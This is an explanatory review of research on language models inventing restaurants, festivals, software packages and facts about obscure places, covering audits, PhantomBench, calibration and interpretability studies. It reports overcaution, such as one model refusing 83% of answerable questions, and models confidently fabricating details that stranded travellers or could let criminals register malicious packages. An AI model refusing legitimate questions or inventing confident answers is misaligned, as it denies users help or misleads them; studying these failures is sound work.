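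Each open question gave a neighbourhood's name and coordinates and asked for ten restaurants within 5 kilometres. It also described the user by age, sex, income and residence, from local resident to tourist, with 320 imagined users per neighbourhood. These details affected the choices; for example, models recommended more expensive places to richer users. The prompt asked for "names only, one per line, with no extra text", which left no room for a model to explain that it had fewer than ten suitable restaurants to suggest.

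Each neighbourhood was treated as a circle with a radius of 5 kilometres. Such a circle covers about 79 square kilometres, more than all of Manhattan, and the circles of adjacent neighbourhoods overlap. A model asked about a quiet residential district could often name famous restaurants in the nearby city centre and be marked correct. The audit therefore probably understates how often models would invent restaurants if they had to stay within the neighbourhood itself.

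### Names that matched no real restaurant

On average, 31.1% of the names matched no real venue in the area. The newer models had lower rates, with OpenAI's falling from 35.2% for GPT-4o mini to 24.3% for GPT-6 Luna, and Google's from 31.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 23.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the overall figure weights the models equally, the fifth model, Meta's Llama 3.3, had a rate of about 41%.

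The audit counts distinct names rather than mentions, so these rates don't measure the share of invented restaurants in a typical list. Invented names probably recur less often than famous ones, and if so, a typical list of ten contained fewer than the three that the rates would imply.

### Which neighbourhoods had higher rates

The researchers used a regression to estimate how the rate of unmatched names changes with each neighbourhood feature while the others stay the same. They also adjusted for city and model, so the estimates compare neighbourhoods in the same city using replies from the same model. The table shows the estimated change in the rate when a feature is one standard deviation higher. The published coefficients are interpreted here as changes in the rate itself because that interpretation fits their standard errors.

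| Feature of the area | Change in the share of unmatched names |
|---|---|
| Total visits to food venues | −9.8 percentage points |
| Share of residents with a bachelor's degree | −5.3 |
| Yelp reviews of the median venue | −2.9 |
| Population density | −1.3 |
| Mix of income levels | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Share of workers who walk to work | +1.8 |
| Median household income | +4.4 |

Models gave more unmatched names in neighbourhoods where people visited food venues less and where the typical venue had fewer reviews. The exposure explanation predicts this, since people have probably written less about such places.

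Richer neighbourhoods, however, had higher rates when the other features were held constant. But income and education tend to rise together, and their estimated effects nearly cancel. A neighbourhood one standard deviation above average in both would have a rate about one point below average, so the regression does not show that models generally did worst in rich areas. In the first version of the audit, New York's rates were lowest in Manhattan and rose towards several neighbourhoods in the outer boroughs.

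Chen and colleagues' tentative explanation is that affluent areas have more niche restaurants with little presence online. The regression already controls for the number of Yelp reviews, so these restaurants would have to be poorly documented in some way that Yelp reviews do not capture. Restaurants in rich areas might also open and close more often, which would leave both the models and the database out of date, but the audit does not test this.

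The largest estimate, for visits, may partly reflect the number of restaurants. The researchers added up the visits to every food venue in an area, so areas with more venues will usually have more visits even if each venue is equally busy. Having more venues also gives an invented name more chances to match a real one. If a model makes up a "Golden Dragon", a real restaurant is more likely to have that name among 5,000 restaurants than among 500. The researchers controlled for the number of venues when they analysed restaurants that models left out, but not in the regression of unmatched names. The Yelp estimate avoids this problem because it uses the median venue, and it is less than a third as large.

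The regression has 1,430 data points, but they come from only 286 neighbourhoods, each measured with five models (the other 18 lacked some data). Because of this and the overlapping circles, the data points are far from independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the published figures.

### What an unmatched name can mean

Chen and colleagues compared names by program, using a database merged from two commercial sources, SafeGraph and Foursquare, in 2024.

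1. The program put each name in lower case, removed punctuation and changed "&" to "and".
2. It converted the name into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared this with the same representation of each local venue's name. To match, the two had to have a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means identical.
3. It also required the venue to be close enough to the centre of the neighbourhood. The cut-off works out at about 10 kilometres.
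4. A name with no venue that passed both tests counted as a hallucination.

The distance test appears to have had no effect, because the researchers define local venues as those within 5 kilometres. By that definition, a real restaurant 6 kilometres away would count as a hallucination. It would be a wrong answer, but the model would not have invented it.

The program could also accept wrong recommendations. Two different restaurants with similar names might score above 0.9, so an invented name could pass as real. A restaurant that had closed but was still in the database would also count as a correct recommendation.

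Missing venues are the more serious problem for comparisons between neighbourhoods. *AGORA cities* (2026), a study of urban fragility that maps businesses in Bologna and Florence, warns that commercial databases such as Foursquare depend on user activity and may under-represent areas with few visitors. Such gaps could account for part of the link between few visits and high hallucination rates.

Adding Yelp listings from 2026 barely changed the ranking of neighbourhoods, but the high correlation behind that finding does not show whether the overall rate changed. If the extra listings had halved every neighbourhood's rate, the correlation would have been 1. The audit shows the new rates only in a chart and does not give their average. The correlation also pools five models and five cities, so large differences between models would help keep it high even if the order of neighbourhoods within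 one city changed more. Yelp may also lack the same little-visited places as the other databases.

In the audit of two areas of Bali, Pitenin also looked up each unmatched name on the web. The four assistants in that audit had web search. They mentioned venues 12,439 times, and in 19.7% of those mentions the name did not initially match anything on the list. After the lookups, these 2,452 mentions fell into the following groups.

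| What the unmatched name turned out to be | Share of unmatched mentions |
|---|---|
| Another name for a listed venue, such as a nickname or a former name | 38.4% |
| A venue that had closed permanently | 3.8% |
| A real venue outside the two areas | 2.4% |
| Probably invented | 0.4% |
| Impossible to verify, or too little evidence to match | 54.6% |

Only one name, mentioned ten times (0.08% of all mentions), seemed to be invented, and Pitenin concludes that the assistants almost never make up venues. But nobody could verify about 11% of mentions, and some of those names may also be invented, so the true share could be anywhere from 0.08% to roughly 11%. The assistants also recommended 14 closed businesses a total of 93 times, so outdated recommendations were a larger confirmed problem than invented ones.

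The Bali figures cannot simply be applied to the American audit, whose main tests gave models no search results. The models had to produce names from memory and probably invented more of them. Tourists and remote workers have also written a great deal about cafés in these parts of Bali. But if a similar share of the unmatched American names were only variants of real ones, the 31.1% would fall to about 19%. Chen and colleagues do not report checking unmatched names one by one, so 31.1% is best read as the share of names the program could not confirm.

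### Web search and a list of real restaurants

Chen and colleagues tested two ways to reduce invention. The first was to give GPT-6 Luna web search for the same open questions. Search significantly lowered the share of unmatched names in only two of the five cities, and the ranking of neighbourhoods stayed almost the same. Search also had mixed results on the county questions in *LocalBench*.

The age of the database may hide part of the benefit of search. A search in 2026 can find a restaurant that opened in 2025, but a database from 2024 will not include it, so the program would count a correct recommendation as a hallucination. A model without search is less likely to know about new restaurants, so this error would affect it less.

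As a second remedy, the researchers gave the model the names and addresses of 100 real venues in each neighbourhood, drawn at random from the database. They told it to choose exactly ten and not to add any others. The share of invented names fell to about zero for every kind of neighbourhood, including those where models had done badly on the open questions.

This shows that current models can reliably copy names from a list when told to. The remedy only works if someone has made the list, and any mistakes in it will carry over. If the database still contained a café that had closed, the model could recommend it and the audit would count the answer as correct. The databases are also likely to have the most gaps for little-visited places, where models most need such a list.

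Even with the list, 41.5% of the listed venues never appeared in a model's 320 replies for the neighbourhood, because the models kept choosing the same places. Each reply could include only ten of the 100 venues, but if the choices had been random, practically every venue would have appeared at least once.

### Why invention and omission are separate failures

The invention rate is the share of the restaurants a model names that do not exist, and the omission rate is the share of real restaurants it leaves out. A model could avoid invention by recommending the same ten real restaurants to everyone, but it would omit almost all the others. It could also avoid omission by naming every restaurant in the city, and still mislead people if it added hundreds of imaginary ones.

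*Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions to test whether models accept invented places and whether they overlook real ones. One question about Haidian District in Beijing offers the real Haidian Library, an invented "Silver Spoon Cafe" and "None of the other options". Choosing the café counts as the first error and choosing "none" as the second.

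The list experiment further separates invention from omission. In the first version of the audit, models failed to mention 96.8% of real venues on the open questions, and many of these omissions could have occurred because the models had never stored the names. The list supplied the names in the prompt, so that explanation doesn't apply to the venues omitted there. Chen and colleagues conclude that better data can fix invention, but that omission also reflects the models' preferences for some venues over others.

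Those preferences partly follow how much people have written about a venue. One standard deviation more Yelp reviews raised a venue's odds of appearing at least once by 39%, compared with 2% for a higher Yelp rating. Pitenin found something similar in Bali, where 85.6% of venues never appeared as a recommendation. Venues with more reviews, a website or more mentions elsewhere on the web had better odds of being recommended. Star ratings were not linked to whether a venue was recommended, only to which recommended venues came first.

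But a lack of documentation cannot explain all the omissions. In the American audit, visits, prices, Yelp reviews and ratings, and the mix of customers' incomes explained only a small part of the differences between venues. When Chen and colleagues simulated a tenth of diners following the models' advice, McDonald's lost more visits than any other business. Every model has certainly learned that McDonald's exists, and it may be reasonable to leave it out of a list of recommendations.

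All five models also ignored the same 18.8% of listed venues, about nine times the 2.0% expected if their omissions were independent. The researchers attribute this to shared patterns in the models' training data. The order of the list could be another cause. The researchers describe drawing each list once and do not mention shuffling it between users, so if models favour names near the top, they would tend to ignore the same names further down. Pitenin cites earlier research showing that the order of candidates affects models' recommendations.

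The 41.5% probably overstates how many restaurants real users would never see. The 320 imagined users differed only in their personal details, and none asked for cheap tacos, a quiet table or somewhere open at midnight. More varied requests would bring up more venues. In Bali, most venues still went unmentioned even though the questions included romantic dinners, vegan food and late-night meals. However, each model there had to search thousands of venues rather than choose from 100.

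### Travellers sent to places that do not exist

A few news reports trace how an invented place reached travellers, but news reports cannot show how often models invent places, since most wrong recommendations go unreported.

The best-documented case is Weldborough Hot Springs, which does not exist. The tour operator's article appeared in July 2025 and promised seven hot springs experiences in Tasmania. It also included the real Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs and, according to Saueurs, a place it called the coldest in Australia. Ralphs (2026), in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, reported that the first calls to the local hotel came in September. The owner was soon getting about five calls a day, and at least two or three people a day turned up looking for the springs.

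The tour company's owner normally reviewed each post from the outside marketing firm, but this article went online without review while the owner was abroad. Neither report names the AI program or gives the prompt, so the cause of the original error is unknown. If the marketing firm asked for seven hot springs, the model may have run out of real ones and invented the rest, as the restaurant models may have done when told to name ten restaurants.

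Saueurs, citing the BBC, describes two tourists who had paid about €140 to reach a remote road in the Andes in search of the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" in Peru, before a local guide overheard their plans and stopped them. The account includes neither the name of the AI system that named the canyon nor what the tourists had asked it. Humantay is a real lake in the Peruvian Andes, so the system may have attached a real name to an imaginary feature. In another case in the same report, ChatGPT gave two travellers in Japan the wrong operating hours for a real mountain ropeway, and they were stranded at the top after dark.

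Some imaginary attractions come from AI-generated videos rather than chatbot errors. The Independent reported that a Malaysian couple travelled to Pengkalan Hulu, in the state of Perak, for a cable car that did not exist. They had seen it in an AI-generated video, which placed the ride in the town of Kuak Hulu and showed a presenter and queues at the ticket office. The person who makes such a video may have intended the fiction, whereas a hallucination is a mistake by the model.

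Information about an event can also be out of date. In September 2026, nearly a dozen tourist buses arrived in the Romanian village of Jurilovca for a fish-soup festival that was not taking place, according to PCWPlus' *Rengeteg turista jelent meg egy, a ChatGPT által meghirdetett halfesztiválon*, a Hungarian report that cites the news site Telex. ChatGPT had announced the festival and even told the village's mayor that it was in full swing. The model may have invented the event or taken the details from a festival held in an earlier year, much as the assistants in Bali used old information about cafés that had closed.

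## Questions about things that do not exist (PhantomBench)

In the restaurant audits, an unmatched name could belong to an invented café or to a real one missing from the database. Researchers can avoid this problem by making up the names themselves. Weldborough Hot Springs, for example, does not exist, so any water temperature a model gives for it is false. In June 2026, Jung and Gonen introduced PhantomBench, a set of 62,411 made-up names, and tested 21 models on all or part of it without web search.

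### How the researchers made up the names

Of these names, 36,901 are technical terms and 25,510 are entities, the researchers' term for specific events, creative works and places. One of the entities is "Methods in Intelligent Human", which a program built and checked as follows.

1. It took the names of real conferences from Wikidata and counted the two- and three-word phrases in them. Phrases that recurred often, such as "Methods in", became patterns.
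2. It collected less common words and phrases from the same names to serve as subject matter. One of these was "Intelligent Human".
3. It joined the pattern to a randomly chosen subject. Because "Methods in" ends with a preposition, the subject went after it.
4. It searched Dolma, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers and code, for the exact name in four styles of capitalisation. It found no match, so it kept the name.

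When the researchers asked about "Methods in Intelligent Human", Gemma 3 12B answered as though it existed.

For technical terms, the program replaced half the words in a real term with words from other terms or blends of those words. For example, it turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" by replacing "nuclear" with a blend of "enteric" and "macromolecule".

About half the names are medical terms. Only 441 come from PopQA's creative works and places, and no category covers cafés or villages. The closest are local events, such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival".

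A name missing from Dolma may still belong to something real. Someone could have held a film festival of that name in a Melbourne pub and advertised it only on posters. Dolma's text also ends in 2023, and an exact search misses names with slightly different wording. The check has a serious weakness for small communities, because a real but undocumented event would pass it just as an invented one would.

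Skipping the check causes the opposite problem, because the models may have already encountered some of the "invented" names. This happened in *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026), which had a model make up names that resembled real ones, then looked up a sample of them in the tested models' training text. The median number of matches ranged from zero to two, depending on the type of fact.

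### Whether it exists, and what it is

PhantomBench's four main types of question ask whether a thing exists, what it means, when it happened or began, and where. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies. It counted a reply as an abstention if the tested model expressed doubt, asked for context, suggested a typo or openly guessed from the parts of the name. The table shows the remaining replies as a share of all replies, with equal weight for each of the benchmark's 17 categories.

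| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Average | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |

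The averages depend heavily on Gemma 3. Without it, the average rate would be 10% for questions about existence and 23% for questions about meaning. But every model hallucinated more often when asked what something meant than when asked whether it existed.

Jung and Gonen conclude that models invent more when a question presumes that its subject exists. That probably explains part of the difference, but the questions also call for answers of different lengths, from a yes or no for "Does it exist?" to a paragraph for "What does it mean?" Questions about dates presume existence too, yet Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on only 1.4% of them, compared with 10% of questions about existence. Jung and Gonen suggest that open questions, such as those about meaning or uses, have a wider range of plausible answers than questions about dates.

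As with PopQA's questions about countries, some names suggest an answer, such as "Melbourne" for the Melbourne Screams festival. On average, the six models said that 19% of invented festivals existed when asked whether they did, but gave a location for 40% when asked where they took place.

### Questions that leave no room to decline

A cleaner test of wording would vary only how easily the model can decline. *PhantomFill* (2026) comes close, although its questions concern missing information rather than made-up names. In one case, it gave thirteen models a social media post with 12,400 likes but no visible replies and asked for the mood of the replies. When GPT-5.5 could answer in ordinary prose, it said 98% of the time that there were no replies to judge, but it invented a mood all 40 times when it had to fill in a required field.

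The required field had no valid entry for missing data, so GPT-5.5 may have noticed the gap and still given an invented answer. The result shows that software built around a model can turn a good answer into an invented one. The restaurant audit may have had a similar effect, because it required ten names and allowed no other text.

Explicit permission to decline does not help every model. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) made up 200 names of bacteria, such as "Solispira lumina", and asked models to rate how much they knew about each. With a short prompt, Llama 3 8B claimed some knowledge of 98% of the names. With a longer prompt that told it to answer "NA" for species that were not real, it still claimed knowledge of 97.5%. A third prompt, which also defined each level of knowledge in detail, lowered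 the rate to 74%.

The researchers gave that third prompt to 57 models released between 2023 and 2025. The models claimed knowledge in 33.6% of replies. Individual models ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 rejected 97.5% of the names. The models only had to rate their knowledge, not describe anything, so these rates are not comparable with those from PhantomBench. But they show that some models could reliably reject made-up names in 2025, at least when the prompt raised the possibility that a name was made up.

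### Size, reasoning and specialist training

The newest models tested in PhantomBench, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS 20B, date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced most of them. But newer models still claimed to recognise some made-up people in the test of public figures described earlier.

Larger models did not consistently do better on PhantomBench. On a sample of 1,200 invented entities, the average rate across the four types of question fell from 27% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 10% at 14 billion parameters, then returned to 27% at 32 billion. For Llama 3, it rose from 5% at 8 billion parameters to 21% at 70 billion. By contrast, in an earlier test, *HalluLens* (2025), Llama 3.1 accepted 7% of invented businesses, events and products at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, but only 2% at 405 billion.

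Models that reason before answering did well when asked whether something existed, but badly when asked other questions about it. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-OSS 20B accepted 5% of the invented entities when asked directly whether they existed, but gave a location for 80%. At the medium setting, it gave a location in 68% of the replies it finished, but it ran out of space on almost half of the questions. The drop may not be a real improvement, because the model may have failed to finish on the names that would otherwise have misled it. PhantomBench also compares reasoning models with different models that do not reason, so other differences in training could explain part of the gap between them.

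The effect of specialist training varied too. A medical version of Gemma 3 4B hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version. A medical version of Mistral 7B did worse than the general version (76% against 67%), as did a legal version on invented legal terms (90% against 64%).

### What a refusal is worth

Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest overall rate of the six models in the table, 7.3%, but it also often refuses to answer questions about real things. In *HalluLens*, it refused 83% of questions that Wikipedia answers, while GPT-4o refused 4%. Jung and Gonen found that the models that refused most often on invented names also tended to refuse more often on well-known real ones. A model that never answered anything would get a perfect score on a test of only invented names.

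A refusal can also contain a falsehood. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related subjects. When they checked these claims on the web, 11 of the 64 replies, or 17.2%, included something false or non-existent. With only 64 replies, the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 28%. Asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", for example, Qwen 3 8B wrote that no such event seemed to be well documented, then described a derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. The hallucination rates above leave out falsehoods like this one that appear in refusals.

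### Invented names as a stand-in for rare ones

Results on invented names are more relevant to small communities if models treat real but obscure things the same way. Jung and Gonen tested this with real terms and entities, calling those that appear at most 15 times in Dolma rare and those that appear at least 500 times common. They measured how often eight models declined to answer four types of question, separately for terms and entities, which gives 64 combinations.

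Across these 64 settings, how often models declined to answer questions about invented names correlated at 0.755 with how often they declined for rare names, and at 0.322 for common names. The models also declined in similar ways for invented and rare names, for instance by saying they were unsure or suggesting a typo.

The correlation means that where models declined to answer more often about invented names, they usually did so about rare names too. It does not show that the two rates were similar, just as the neighbourhood rankings in the restaurant audit did not.

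The 64 settings are not independent either, because each model accounts for eight of them. A generally cautious model will decline often on both kinds of name, which alone could produce much of the correlation. The result is better evidence for ranking models by caution than for predicting how any of them will respond to a question about a particular village festival.

The weaker correlation for common names has a partly different cause. When models declined to answer about something well known, it was often because the question did not fit, such as one asking for the date or location of a medical term. Such replies are weak evidence of whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, and they may exaggerate the contrast with rare names.

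The rate at which a model declines to answer also doesn't measure how accurate its answers are. When a model answers a question about an invented festival, it is always wrong, but an answer about a rare real one may be right, so PhantomBench cannot supply a hallucination rate for rare subjects. It also counts both "That festival does not exist" and "I don't know that festival" as successful abstentions, although the first reply is false and potentially harmful if the festival is real but undocumented.

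The invented names may also be easier or harder to recognise than real ones. Two people rated samples of both on a five-point scale. Invented entities averaged 2.64 for how specific they seemed, compared with 3.62 for rare real ones. They also scored lower for plausibility, 3.71 against 4.29. This second difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only 12 rare entities and could easily have missed a real difference. A careful model might flag "Methods in Intelligent Human" as suspicious because it sounds odd, which is rarely true of a real village hall's name. There is also some evidence of a difference inside models. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) found that the internal activity of small Polish models partly distinguished obscure real athletes from invented ones.

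*HalluLens* uses names closer to those of small businesses, such as a made-up Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. The researchers had models invent businesses in 90 cities and events in 90 countries, then searched the web to check that none of the names existed. GPT-4o accepted 19% of a set that combined these names with some invented products. The researchers also grouped the cities and countries by how often books mention them, which could have shown whether models invent more about obscure places. But *HalluLens* reports that models accepted the fewest invented names in places with middling coverage, then contradicts this by explaining why models hallucinate most there.

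### Made-up software packages

Public software registries provide a firmer way to establish that something does not exist. They list the packages of ready-made code that programmers can download. The registry for JavaScript is npm, and the one for Rust is crates.io, where packages are called crates. Programmers can't install a package from a registry if its name is missing, unless someone later registers that name.

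*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, September 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 programming requests that no one could fulfil. Twenty-two named a non-existent npm package or Rust crate. The five models with at least 80 billion parameters fabricated details about these packages in 85% of their replies. MiniMax-M3 did so for half of the 22 requests, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss 120B did so for all of them.

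When asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that does not exist, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, a list of settings and a security tip. MiniMax-M3 described another nonexistent package as a lightweight library from Microsoft. Criminals can exploit such errors by registering a package under a name that models often recommend and filling it with malicious code.

The 85% rate includes replies in which a model warned that the package might not exist but still wrote code for it. PhantomBench's judge would probably have counted some of these as abstentions. Across all 270 requests, such replies made up 19% of hallucinations, so counting them probably does not account for most of the rate. The models did sometimes refuse, declining 31% of the impossible requests but only one of 1,547 similar requests that they could fulfil.

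Larger models were much better at recognising requests that broke a mathematical or logical rule, hallucinating on 32% of them, compared with 84% for models with up to 7 billion parameters. On invented npm packages and crates, the larger models still hallucinated 85% of the time, compared with 100% for the smaller ones. A likely reason is that models can't learn a general rule for which package names people have registered. There is also no such rule for which village festivals and cafés exist.

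The models usually detected misspellings of real package names and fabricated details for only 14% of those requests. Unlike a well-formed invented name, a misspelling resembles a name the model has learned, so the model can correct it.

Hallucination rates varied with wording here too. Models hallucinated on 64% of impossible requests framed as writing internal documentation, compared with 43% of those from someone who said they were learning the language. Dasu and colleagues worded each request only one way, so differences between the tasks may explain part of this gap. They estimate that the true difference between documentation requests and those from learners and casual users is between 8 and 34 percentage points.

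Models invent far fewer packages when the user does not supply a false name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested newer models on ordinary programming requests and found rates of 3.6% to 5.0%, apparently as a share of all the packages the models mentioned. The gap between these rates and 85% may also reflect differences in models and tasks, but it suggests that asking a model for directions to Weldborough Hot Springs is riskier than asking which hot springs Tasmania has. Programmers can check a suggested package against the registry, but travellers have no complete list of hot springs, festivals or village cafés to consult.

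## Whether a model's confidence falls on obscure subjects

Travellers could spot doubtful answers more easily if a model showed less confidence about places it rarely encountered in training. Confidence usually falls on obscure subjects, but often by much less than accuracy. The size of the drop depends on how researchers measure confidence.

### Four measures of confidence

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence in an answer in several ways. Suppose a model replies that the water at Weldborough Hot Springs is 38°C. A model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability, so researchers who can see these numbers can check the probability of "38". They can also ask the question ten times. If the replies range from 29°C to 45°C, the model is probably guessing. They can ask the model how sure it is, in words or on a scale from 0 to 100. If they have access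 to the model's internal activity, they can train a probe, a small program that uses this activity to predict whether an answer is right.

Researchers often compare these measures using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports average AUROCs on PopQA of 0.65 for the confidence that models stated, 0.83 for the probability of the answer's tokens and 0.88 for a probe. Models designed to reason did little better on stated confidence, at 0.68.

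Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, also tested agreement between repeated answers, using six older models and questions about films, songs and basketball players. Agreement and token probability each distinguished right answers from wrong ones about 77% of the time. The models' judgments of whether they could answer correctly were right 63% of the time. Most chatbot users cannot see token probabilities or internal activity, so they will probably learn more by asking a question several times than by asking the chatbot how sure it is.

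### Calibration on popular and obscure subjects

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

| Questions | Correct | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous cities | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| Villages | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| All 200 | 55% | 82.5% | 27.5 points |

The model's confidence is 25 points lower for villages than for famous cities, but its accuracy is 70 points lower. Someone who had learned to trust its confidence on famous cities would expect 70 out of 100 answers about villages to be correct, but only 20 would be.

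The drop in confidence is still useful. If every answer had exactly its group's average confidence, a user could ignore anything below 80% and avoid most of the errors. Software could rescale the scores, turning 95% into 90% and 70% into 20%, which would make the model perfectly calibrated. But neither step would show which 20 of the answers about villages were right. A confidence score can therefore be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, one score based on the model's attention was off by only 5 percentage points on average, but its AUROC was just 0.61.

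Ni and colleagues found a pattern much like the one in the example. The table shows how often three of their models were right and the average probability those models assigned to the tokens in their answers.

| Model | Film directors: right / confidence | Song performers: right / confidence | Players' birthplaces: right / confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% / 99% | 72% / 95% | 35% / 79% |
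| Llama 3 8B | 72% / 90% | 36% / 79% | 13% / 60% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 44% / 88% | 19% / 84% | 8% / 80% |

Llama's confidence was 30 points lower for players than for films, and its accuracy was 58 points lower. Qwen's confidence was only 8 points lower, although its accuracy was 36 points lower.

Popularity explains only part of these differences, because the three sets also cover different kinds of fact. Among the questions GPT-3.5 answered correctly, the median film had pages in 22 language editions of Wikipedia, the median song in 10 and the median player in 9. Songs and players were about equally well known by this measure, so the scores for players are probably lower because people rarely write about a player's birthplace.

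The wrong birthplaces show how a model can sound confident about a small town it has never learned about. GPT-3.5's wrong answers were usually much better-known cities than the correct ones, with Wikipedia pages in a median of 186 languages, compared with 75 for the correct answers. It also repeated the same cities, so only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. For songs, its confidence in a wrong performer rose with the number of Wikipedia articles that mentioned both the performer and the song (a correlation of 0.66). Ni and colleagues conclude that a familiar name or a strong association can make a model overconfident in its answer.

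*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found something similar in multiple-choice tests. Models' confidence averaged 54% to 59% whether they chose an obscure name or a famous one, but they were right 45% of the time when they chose an obscure name and 3% when they chose a famous one. The 3% figure suggests that many questions used famous names as wrong options, so it does not apply to ordinary questions. When the correct choice was "None of the above", models picked it 11% of the time and the most famous name 34% of the time.

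Ni and colleagues then trained a small program to adjust a model's confidence using the popularity of the subject and the answer, and how often the two appear together on Wikipedia. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 77% to 25%. Rescaling the confidence scores without this information improved calibration almost as much. Counting how often the subject and answer appear together mainly helped separate right answers from wrong ones, raising AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88. The researchers set any missing count to zero, so a café without an article would get the same low counts whether the model's answer about it was right or wrong.

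### How a model recognises a name

A model can decline to answer a question about an unfamiliar village only if it has an internal signal that the name is unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such a signal in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024).

1. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the names in between.
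2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of simpler patterns, only a few of which are active at once. They recorded which patterns were active at the end of each name.
3. They chose the patterns that best separated known names from unknown ones across all four categories.

In the smaller Gemma 2 model, one pattern was active for LeBron James and San Francisco, and another for a made-up player called Wilson Brown, a city called Anthon and a non-existent Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". Each pattern was active for quite different kinds of subject, which suggests that they track recognition in general.

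To test whether these patterns affect behaviour, the researchers changed their strength while the model answered 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the smaller Gemma 2 decline almost all of them, as well as a separate question about a famous player. Removing the pattern made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" pattern made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to describe, but reduced refusals only slightly across the 100 questions. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama.

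These interventions show that the patterns can cause a model to decline to answer or invent an answer. They are weaker evidence of how much the patterns matter in ordinary use, because the added signal was about twice as strong as the model's normal activity at that point.

Ferrando and colleagues found the patterns in the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Assistant training therefore seems to have connected refusals to a signal that already existed. The signal also affects how the model looks up facts. When a name is unfamiliar, the parts of the model that normally extract facts about a subject draw less information from the name.

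Models' answers do not reliably reflect their internal signal of whether a name is familiar. When researchers asked one model whether it was sure it knew an unknown player or film, its answers leaned towards "yes". Brzezinka found a wider gap between internal activity and answers in the Polish Bielik models. Their internal activity separated familiar names from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, but "I don't know" appeared only twice in 2,520 answers.

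Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the process in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They tested it with an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. The model wrote "pickleball" when completing a sentence about which sport he plays, but when asked the question in its role as an assistant, it answered that it could find no record of him.

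The researchers found patterns in the assistant that lead it to reply that it cannot answer. These patterns appear to be active by default in any conversation with a user, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other patterns, associated with known subjects and answers, which suppress the refusal and let the model reply "basketball".

When the researchers activated the "known" patterns for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those patterns for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unfamiliar name" patterns did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, and most effects required much stronger activity than normal. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.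 Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those.

### A familiar name with an unknown fact

If a familiar name switches off a model's tendency to decline, the model should be prone to invent an answer when it recognises a subject but lacks the particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues found such a case. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the "known" patterns were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline.

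The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers. Batson has written papers, so a correct answer existed, but the refusal did not mislead anyone.

The same mechanism could affect small places. A model might decline to answer a question about the village hall in a place with an unusual name, but invent opening hours for the hall in a village that shares its name with a famous city. Neither study tested such cases.

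Brzezinka's results also show that a model can recognize a subject without being reliable about it. The internal signal for familiarity was strong at every model size, but the smallest Bielik model was reliable about none of 42 familiar athletes, and the version with 11 billion parameters was reliable about 19.

### Errors with and without stored knowledge

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling stored knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. They distinguish two kinds of hallucination. An unassociated hallucination does not come from anything stored about the subject, as when a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston answers that she was born in Portland. An associated hallucination comes from applying a learned link to the wrong question. For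 example, a model may answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned a strong link between Obama and that city, which the paper describes as the place where he studied.

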